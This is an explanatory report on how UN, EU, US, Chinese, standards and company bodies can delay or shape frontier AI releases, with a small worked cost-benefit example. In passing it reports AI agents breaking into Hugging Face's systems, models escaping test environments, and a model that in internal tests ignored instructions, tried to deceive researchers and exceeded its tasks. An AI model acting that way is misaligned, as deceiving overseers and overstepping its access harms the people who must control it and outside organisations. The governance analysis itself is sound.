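# International scientific bodies and the pace of AI deployment

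## What international scientific bodies are, and how a release can be delayed

An international scientific body is a group of experts from several countries that assesses, measures or advises on a technology but does not make law. Such bodies have existed for years for climate change and biodiversity, and governments and researchers have recently set up several for artificial intelligence. Most of the AI systems these experts study come from private companies, which decide for themselves when to release them.

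Suppose a company is about to release a new model and a group of scientists thinks the release is too early. The group cannot order the company to wait, but it can change what other people know, agree on or demand, and some of those people can make the company wait.

### Types of body

Assessment panels review existing research and report to governments at regular intervals. The UN General Assembly created one for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and their mandate is to inform policy decisions without recommending particular ones. The International AI Safety Report is a similar review, but it is not produced by a standing UN body. A large team of researchers writes it under Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also co-chairs the UN Panel.

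Other bodies do more practical work. National AI safety and security institutes are government offices that test models. They belong to an international network and have run joint tests. Standards committees, such as the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, write agreed definitions and procedures. Scientists can also meet without an official mandate, through national academies or at gatherings such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western researchers draft joint statements.

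### The stages before a release

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, goes through roughly four stages. The first is training, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text (pretraining) and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The second is internal use, when the company's staff work with the model, often to write code or to help build its successor. The third is a limited release to selected customers or testers, and the fourth is a general release to everyone. The company can still alter or withdraw the model if it runs on the company's servers, but if the company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall them.

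Outsiders usually first hear of a model near the end of this sequence. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that many decisions about safeguards, deployment thresholds and access are made inside private firms, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Two cases from autumn 2026 fit that description. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The public learned on 28 September that the company had already decided to hold it back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 November that it was already delaying the training of its next model.

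A few outsiders see models earlier. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as organisations with such access at Anthropic. A panel that reports once a year has no comparable access and will see most models only after launch. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6 Sol and Luna within a month. The UN Panel also issues shorter thematic briefs between its annual reports, which shortens the delay, but these still depend on public information.

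### Delaying a release, changing its terms and slowing development

The word "delay" covers several different decisions, and even careful readers mix them up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described three of them in a single essay in November 2026:

- The company put back the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the alignment of the model and the security around its weights.
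- It paused the general release of some new models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful use, were good enough.
- It limited the internal use of one frontier model while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring.

CyberScoop reported that the six-week delay applied to the public release. The Associated Press story in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) said it applied to training, as did the essay passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The difference matters because holding back a finished model gives the public the same model later, while putting off training delays the next generation for everyone, including the company's own researchers. Adding a classifier or restricting access to vetted customers changes the conditions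 of release and may or may not change the date.

Pacing means deliberately influencing when more capable systems are developed or released, without necessarily stopping work. Its advocates mostly focus on development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A few months earlier, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

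Others would rather intervene at deployment. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments from British scientists on the GPT-6.1 Astra decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, wanted companies to slow deployment while risks remain unaddressed and to continue the research needed to understand them. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought slowing development was beside the point and asked for enforceable rules led by governments.

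Much of this disagreement is about where the harm would arise. A later or more restricted release directly addresses misuse by the public, but changing the release date does not address harm from what a model does inside the company developing it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A later public launch would not by itself have prevented the break-in.

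A company can also hold back a model's release without slowing development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The public would then wait indefinitely, while the company could keep using the model to build the next one. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI. Anthropic plans to try waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones. The wait is aimed at this use of AI to build better AI, which a release delay does not affect.

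### A ladder of tools

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international institutions could perform for AI. Some, such as developing frontier systems or spreading access to them, have little to do with release dates. The rest include building consensus about risks, setting standards and supporting their use, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computer chips. With a few additions, these can be ranked from least to most binding.

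| Tool | What the body does | What must still happen before a release moves |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Publishes an assessment or a warning | Someone with power over the release reads it and decides to act |
| Convene | Brings scientists, officials or companies together | The participants agree on something and keep to it |
| Measure | Tests models, or defines how to test them | The company gives access, and someone decides which result is bad enough to wait for |
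| Set a standard | Writes down a minimum practice | Companies adopt it, or a law or contract requires it |
| Issue a formal alert | Warns an authority through an official channel | The authority uses its own powers |
| Certify | Attests that a model or company meets a standard | A law, insurer or buyer insists on the certificate |
| Block | Forbids the release, or withholds something it needs | The company obeys, or the authority enforces the order |

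Scientific bodies for AI mostly have limited powers. The UN's scientific panel informs governments, and the UN convenes them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced that governments would hear its findings at a Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Measuring and setting standards produce baselines, which are shared definitions, measurements or minimum practices for comparing AI systems and their developers. The next stronger power is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a general-purpose model that the European Union's scientific panel can send to the EU's AI Office.

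There are fewer examples above that level. Ho and colleagues found early standards work by ISO and IEC in 2023, but little support for putting standards into practice and little oversight or certification. The controls on inputs they cited were export restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment, imposed by the American, Japanese and Dutch governments. None of the bodies described above can block a release.

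The ladder ranks tools by how far they bind a company, but a more binding tool does not always have more effect. Timing and access matter at least as much. An evaluator who finds a serious fault a month before launch, and tells the people who decide, may well delay the release when a widely ignored standard would not.

### Control and influence

Only the company and any government with the legal power to stop it directly control when a model is released. Everyone else has to work through them. People disagree about how much influence can achieve without that power behind it. Amodei compared METR's independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. He added that Amodei's concern had not been strong enough to delay Anthropic's stock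 market listing.

Amodei bases his case for influence without penalties on recruitment. He asked candidates who accepted a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had persuaded them, and those companies "almost without fail" became more interested in that practice. He has sometimes seen something similar with customers and the media. This is a chief executive's recollection about his own firm, without figures, so it shows that the mechanism exists but not how strong it is. It also concerns adopting practices, which burdens a company less than delaying a launch.

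An international scientific body can delay a release mainly through governments. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need enough freedom from politics to be credible. When that balance fails, the institution loses authority. Even when it holds, others have to act on the science. "What we do with it is now up to all of us," UN Secretary-General António Guterres said when the UN's AI panel published its preliminary report (UN News, 2026).

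Scientific warnings can also delay a release through the courts, though more slowly. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. Under such a rule, a court could find that a careful company should have known about a published scientific warning, so the company's lawyers would have a reason to read it before launch. Insurers could ask for an independent test before covering a product, and large buyers could require one in their contracts.

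Public opinion affects all of these. CyberScoop described a broad voter backlash against AI in the US midterm elections of November 2026, and the leader of the House Democrats had promised in September to make AI regulation a priority. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its training delay, although investors might be expected to oppose delays. One day's price is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that delays always lower share prices.

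### How to tell whether a body caused a delay

Several kinds of evidence can help show whether scientific bodies change release dates. Founding documents establish what a body is allowed to do, though it may never use those powers. Theory can be used to work out when new information should change a decision to wait. It also covers the evidence dilemma, in which acting early means relying on weak evidence, while waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late. Historical cases cover the whole path from warning to delay, but there are few of them and the technologies differ from AI. Statistics and experiments are better at isolating the effect of expert advice, usually on public officials and seldom on companies. For AI itself, published assessments show what scientists had made known and when, and joint tests show whether several institutes can measure the same model and agree on the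 result. Release records give dates and stated reasons, and most of the reasons come from the companies.

When a release is delayed after a warning, it is hard to establish that the warning caused the delay. On 21 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on the Hugging Face break-in. In it, the Panel warned that safeguards were not advancing as fast as capabilities. A week later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Someone who saw only those two dates might credit the Panel.

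At least three other things could have caused the delay. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and Gangwar relayed reports that in internal tests it had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) notes that the company had also faced weeks of fierce criticism after its models broke out of test environments. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day. The summer's break-in probably led to much of this. The Panel's brief was about the break-in, which also fed the criticism of OpenAI, so the brief and the delay could share a cause without either having affected the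 other.

The scientists whose comments the Science Media Centre published on 29 September were reacting to a decision already taken, so their comments cannot have caused it. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna at about the time the Panel's brief came out, which makes it harder to argue that the brief had made the company cautious about releases in general. The planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra gives a date to measure the delay against. Many delays can't be measured this way, because a company can move an unannounced launch without having to explain the change.

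Better evidence would be a dated internal record of decision-makers citing a body's finding and then changing the plan. It would also help to compare similar companies, only some of which had received the finding before their launches. Without either, we have to rely heavily on a company's own account, which may be incomplete. Anthropic's training delay came within weeks of METR's published finding that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. He had already called for slower progress in September, before the finding appeared, so METR's report cannot have been the source of the idea. The report may still have affected when Anthropic acted or how long the delay lasted, but the public statements don't show whether it did.

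## What the founding documents allow: scientific bodies, regulators and companies compared

The founding documents of outside bodies are public. They set out who may ask a company for data, whether the company has to answer, and who, if anyone, can keep a model off the market. A company's reasons for delaying a model are harder to establish, because public statements rarely make them clear. The European Commission has the strongest powers, but they have applied only since August 2026.

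### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution A/RES/79/325, set up the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and other groups. The resolution gives the Panel's members three-year terms and excludes military AI from their work.

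The Panel's task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and no clause requires a company or a government to hand over test results or give the Panel access to a model. Members may consult outside experts informally, and a company could volunteer information that way.

The annual report must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel could report, for instance, that nobody has shown that a certain safeguard works on AI agents. If it then advised companies to postpone their launches, it would probably exceed its mandate.

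Nobody has to respond to the Panel's findings. The Panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. At the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, governments are due to seek "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. Any agreement would feed into a wider UN review of digital policy and would not bind companies.

The Panel has more freedom over timing. The resolution does not require a request or government approval for thematic briefs, so members could publish one within weeks of an incident.

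Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep the disclosures up to date. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The resolution bars UN employees from membership but not employees of AI companies, who can serve if they declare the connection. Company employees may know more than academics about how companies build and release models, but their presence could make the Panel appear less impartial about their employers.

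The Panel's funding and renewal are less secure. The UN Secretariat has to support it from existing resources, and the Assembly encouraged states, foundations and private companies to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The Assembly will review the Panel at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, before the first members' terms end, and may then decide whether the Panel continues. Governments that dislike the Panel's findings will therefore have an early chance to end or change the Panel.

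### How the EU's scientific panel raises an alert

The European Union's scientific panel comes closest to having a formal trigger. Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 experts on 1 June 2026, for two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and the Commission lists Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the UN panel, as a member.

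The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the members to come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each country in this group gets one to three members, as long as qualified people apply. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This is stricter than the UN's rule, which requires only disclosure.

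The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert. Under *Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, the panel may send one when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). An alert about systemic risk can lead the Commission to designate the model formally. The company must then assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack, but designation does not itself postpone a release.

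An alert goes through these steps:

1. Members begin preparing the alert, which they can do at any time on their own initiative.
2. If they need information from the company, a member acting as rapporteur asks the AI Office to obtain it. At least a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, must support the request. The AI Office has two weeks to accept or refuse.
3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all the members, which is 31 votes on a full panel.
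4. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel, with the facts, its reasons and a contact at the company.
5. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its own powers or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when the alert is complete.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, so gathering evidence that persuades 31 people is likely to be the harder task. A request for company documents must show that the rapporteur could not do the work without them. The AI Office weighs the request against the company's trade secrets. Even if it agrees, only the rapporteur and the appointed contributors may read what the company sends, and only for a limited time, so the other members would have to vote largely on their colleagues' account of it.

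These steps also take time. A panel that asks for documents first could wait two weeks for the AI Office's answer, then however long the company has to reply, and then another two weeks after the vote. The company does not have to delay its model in the meantime, so an alert prepared from scratch could easily arrive after the launch.

### What the AI Office can do with an alert

The AI Office can close an alert without taking action. If it decides to act, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, and can then use any of several powers.

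The Office can ask for documents and other information under the European Commission's *Article 91*. *Article 92* covers evaluations of the model itself and lists a qualified alert about a concrete risk as a reason to conduct one. Under both articles, the Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and ask about its internal tests and safeguards.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) allows the Commission's evaluators to receive the same access as the company's own employees, including to the model's weights and the computers that run it. The Commission can make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. It may also appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators without an open call, so a scientist who could see only selected documents while preparing an alert might be able to examine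 the model itself a few weeks later.

The European Commission can then act against the model itself. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it may request that a company reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a company's promises to reduce a risk legally binding. The Act requires an evaluation showing "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission requests risk reduction. It sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, although a court would probably still expect strong evidence.

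The Commission can fine a company that does not comply with a request for information. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

The European Commission would more likely use interim measures to delay a model than to withdraw one. Its July rules allow it to keep a model off the market in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. But it must first find, on initial evidence, that the company has broken the law. An alert that a model is dangerous would not be enough by itself. The Commission would also need signs of a breach, such as a failure to assess and reduce systemic risks as the Act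 requires. The order would apply only in the EU, so the company could still launch elsewhere on the planned date.

The Commission's powers over models still in development are less clear. Stan wrote that it can evaluate models before release, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that the cases raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. If it doesn't, the Commission's powers would begin at about the time a company's decision to release is nearly final.

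### Whether the panel has used its power

The Commission's published accounts of the panel up to 25 November 2026 do not mention a qualified alert. The panel may have sent one privately, since the rules protect confidential business information and do not expressly list alerts among the documents the Commission must publish.

The panel has instead worked with the AI Office more informally. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, the difficulty of monitoring them and AI that improves itself. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members then contributed questions to the information requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had broken containment, whether it had affected the EU, and how they had since changed their safety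 practices.

The AI Office can ask such questions without an alert, but an alert requires it to decide within two weeks whether to act. If a panel already has the Office's attention, contributing questions is quicker than winning 31 votes for an alert. Neither the questions nor the meeting is publicly known to have changed a release date.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories asked EU leaders to follow up the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

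### Testing institutes, the OECD and standards committees

The international network of AI institutes is based on a joint mission statement rather than a treaty. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 to cooperate on research, testing and guidance. They later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network cannot require a company to provide access to a model. It relies on the access its members have at home, which usually depends on voluntary agreements with developers. The European Commission, however, can fine a company that refuses access. An institute that examines an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement may be unable to share the results with the rest of the network.

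The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, works through recommendations. Its 2019 AI Principles are not legally binding. Since February 2025 it has also run a voluntary reporting scheme in which companies answer the same questions about how they manage AI risks. This makes companies easier to compare, but the OECD does not test their models to check the answers.

ISO and IEC are non-governmental organisations in which national standards bodies vote on technical documents. Their joint AI committee produced ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. An auditor can certify a company against it, but the certificate covers the company's procedures, so a certified company can still release a dangerous model. In Europe, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is writing more detailed standards to accompany the AI Act.

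An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. A committee that wrote a test for today's frontier models would publish it after newer models had replaced them. Definitions and procedures, such as what counts as a serious incident or who must sign off test results, last longer.

Some governments want an international body with a stronger role. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the EU has backed an initiative led by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Both are still proposals, so it is too early to compare their powers with those of existing bodies.

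### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Companies can ignore a standard until someone with power over them adopts it. Legislators sometimes do this by copying a definition. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, so wording that began in a non-binding recommendation now helps decide which products the Act covers.

Legislators can also attach a legal benefit to a standard. Once the Commission publishes the reference of a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. A company may use another method but must then show that it works. In California, large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they incorporate national and international standards, but they don't have to adopt any particular standard.

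Buyers can have a similar effect. A hospital system or a government department can refuse to buy from a company that has no certificate, without involving lawmakers. This works best when the buyer is large and has other suppliers.

Trade law also gives international standards influence over national rules. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments that write technical regulations must generally base them on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. This can spread a good standard to many countries, but it can also make a weak one harder to exceed, because a government that wants stricter tests may have to justify them to its trading partners. The agreement covers goods, so lawyers could argue about whether it applies to a model that customers use over the internet.

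Any of these routes could delay a release if the standard included a test before launch and a law, contract or customer required compliance, because the company would have to wait for the result. So far, the clearest delay connected with AI standards has been to the EU's AI Act. The Commission had asked for the Act's standards by April 2025, but the European committee was late, and the EU postponed duties for high-risk systems partly because of this. One of these duties, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, was originally due in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, as Uuk notes.

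### Regulators in the United States and China

The US federal government can see some models early but has not given itself the power to stop their release. President Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity and frontier AI on 2 June 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" access to models before release, so that they can find and fix software vulnerabilities. It expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or clearance of models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) also reported that officials gain no authority to approve or block a launch.

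The government can have access for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, as TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* noted. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* later reported that the scheme was final.

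The review could delay a model's public release by up to a month if the company waits until the model is finished to hand it over, but it need not cause any delay if the company shares the model while its own tests are still running. A company that receives a bad result can still release the model, though ignoring a government warning might count against it in a later lawsuit or when it tries to sell to federal agencies.

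The arrangement is also hard to connect with international science. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, describes classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency administers. American officials can use them to compare models, but foreign scientists can't check or repeat them. Trusted partners may learn more, although Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that the government may ask them for sensitive information and a continuing commitment in return.

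American states have gone further on disclosure. The law firm Pillsbury points to frontier-model laws in California and New York, and to a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys it. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, while New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so officials get information about a stage that release rules usually miss. California does not approve models before launch, so a company that publishes the required documents can keep to its planned release date.

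China has a more regular check before public release. Under rules in force since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, officials treat a completed filing as a condition for public launch. Under a Chinese technical standard, providers should test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, many of them about political and other prohibited content. A technical standard can therefore affect release dates when a regulator uses it to decide who may launch. The Chinese rules do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public in mainland China, and no international body takes part in the filing process.

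### Companies and the White House Accord

In the United States and in most other countries, the company itself takes the final decision. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

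- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and guard against the model hacking or entering other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and the auditors and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

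The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Basu noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that the text refers only vaguely to possible future "laws or regulations". Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

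Neither account names anyone who can stop a release. The board committee comes closest, because it must make sure problems are fixed and a company's directors can normally overrule its managers. It could treat delaying a release as part of the fix. The auditor's task is narrower, since good controls can detect a fault that managers then decide to accept. Neither account includes a requirement to show the government the auditor's report, or any role for an international body.

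The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also covers who is responsible. Companies can voluntarily sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

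The code ties these duties to a model's release more closely than the accord does. Signatories agree to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, and to give the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. The company still decides first whether the risks are acceptable, but it has to explain that judgement to an authority that can order an evaluation. A published finding from a scientific body could make a weak explanation harder to defend.

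Companies have also written their own release rules. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that a safety committee of its board could delay a launch until the company had addressed safety concerns. Under Anthropic's policy of October 2024, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy decided whether to release a model, and would inform the board before going ahead. A company can use such rules to stop a launch within hours, faster than any EU or UN procedure. But it can also rewrite them, and outsiders usually have no right to enforce them.

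The table compares the powers that each body has on paper.

| Body | Access to models | What it can require | Speed | Who must act on its findings | Power over release dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | None by right | Nothing from companies | One report a year, with briefs at any time | Nobody | None |
| EU scientific panel | Documents through the AI Office; members can examine models if the Commission appoints them as evaluators | A decision from the AI Office on an alert | Two weeks for the AI Office to process a complete alert | The AI Office, which may close the alert | Indirect |
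| European Commission, including the AI Office | Up to employee level, including weights | Information, access, risk reduction, restriction or withdrawal | Sets its own deadlines and can order urgent measures | The company, which risks a fine | Can keep a model off the EU market if it finds initial evidence of a breach |
| Network of AI institutes | Whatever each member has at home | Nothing as a network | Depends on access and agreement among members | Nobody | None as a network |
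| OECD | None | Nothing from companies | Periodic reports | Nobody | None |
| Standards committees | None | Nothing, unless a law, contract or buyer refers to the standard | About three years for a typical ISO standard | Whoever has adopted the standard | Indirect, if the standard requires a test before launch |
| US federal government under the June 2026 order | Voluntary early access | Nothing from developers before a release | Up to 30 days before wider release | The company may choose to act | None under the order |
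| California and New York | None before release | Published safety information and incident reports | By deployment for California's model reports; 15 days or 72 hours for most incidents | The company, which must make the disclosures | None directly |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Testing as part of the filing process | A security assessment and a filing for services it covers | Before public launch | The provider | Can in practice hold up a public launch in mainland China |
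| AI company, including its board | Full | Any change to its own model | Immediate | Its managers and staff | Full, unless an authority intervenes |

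## Theory: when shared evidence changes the decision to wait

A scientific body that cannot stop a release has to change the beliefs or incentives of people who can. Researchers who study expert advice have two main explanations of when it affects decisions. Economists have modeled a harder case, in which a company believes a warning but still has good reason to go ahead.

### How experts gain influence

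In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on international policy, Haas (1992) used the idea of epistemic communities to explain experts' influence. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. Economists as a whole don't qualify, because they share methods but not values. Neither do interest groups, which have no agreed account of causes despite their shared values. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on.

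Officials turn to such a network when they face a problem they don't understand and can't solve without other countries. The experts explain the likely results of each option, and officials may come to see their country's interests differently. If members of the network take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the original problem. Haas thought this process often starts only after a crisis, because officials don't always notice how little they understand.

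On this account, a scientific warning is most likely to influence officials after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, provided that experts agree about what went wrong. Haas observed that when experts split into factions, officials tend to decide on political grounds. The UN Panel's rules spread its seats across countries and employers, so the Panel probably contains several schools of thought rather than one epistemic community. Officials can also use expert advice to justify a "wait and watch" policy until someone else is responsible, and AI releases continue while they wait.

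Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, paid less attention to who the experts are and more to how they produce information. They studied water management in the United States, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries, and concluded that useful information needs three attributes:

- Salience means that the information bears on a decision someone actually faces and arrives in time for it.
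- Credibility means that the audience finds it scientifically sound.
- Legitimacy means that the audience thinks the process was fair and took its concerns into account.

Information that falls too low on one attribute usually fails, however well it does on the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, addressed questions of little interest to its intended readers, who largely ignored it. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the group's journal article, argues that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they raise all three attributes at once. This is difficult because the attributes can conflict. Scientists who consult officials learn which questions matter, but may then appear to have given in to political pressure.

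A scientific body that wants to influence a launch directly needs speed and technical detail, because a company's managers need a finding about their model before they launch it. They have little reason to care whether 190 governments thought the process fair. Governments that are supposed to act together do care, so a body that works through them needs legitimacy first, and winning their trust takes time. Haas would give a small, like-minded group a good chance of influencing decisions if its members held influential posts, even if outsiders had no say in its work. Cash and colleagues would expect those outsiders to disregard the group's findings. Neither account comes from studying technology companies, so applying them to a launch decision takes some guesswork.

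### When a test is worth the delay

Evidence is rarely strong, relevant and early at once, which creates the evidence dilemma. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that early measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary".

An example with invented numbers shows what the right choice depends on. Suppose that releasing a model gains 100 if it is safe and loses 600 if it is not, and that it has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. Releasing it now is worth 90 − 60 = 30 on average. Testing it first would delay the release, which loses 10. The test catches 80 per cent of unsafe models but wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe ones, and the company does not release a model that fails.

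The model has an 85.5 per cent chance of being safe and passing the test, and a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe and passing anyway. Testing first is therefore worth 85.5 − 12 − 10 = 63.5, more than twice as much as releasing now.

The company may weigh the release differently. If it keeps all the gains but bears only a fifth of the loss, because most of the harm falls on other people, it loses 120 from an unsafe release instead of 600.

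| Whose costs and gains | Cost of delay | Release now | Test first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 10 | 30 | 63.5 | Test |
| Company bearing a fifth of the loss | 10 | 78 | 73.1 | Release |
| Society | 50 | 30 | 23.5 | Release |

The company skips a test that society would want, even though it has read the evidence correctly. With a delay cost of 10, society gains from testing whenever the chance of an unsafe model is above about 3 per cent, while the company gains only above about 15 per cent. A scientific assessment that raised the company's estimate from 10 to 16 per cent would persuade it to test without any new law, but one that confirmed the 10 per cent estimate would not change its decision, however credible the assessment was.

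The company would also choose to test if liability law made it bear a little over 30 per cent of the loss, or if the delay cost it less than about 5. A scientific body could help reduce the cost of delay by preparing a test in advance, so that the company could run it alongside its own tests.

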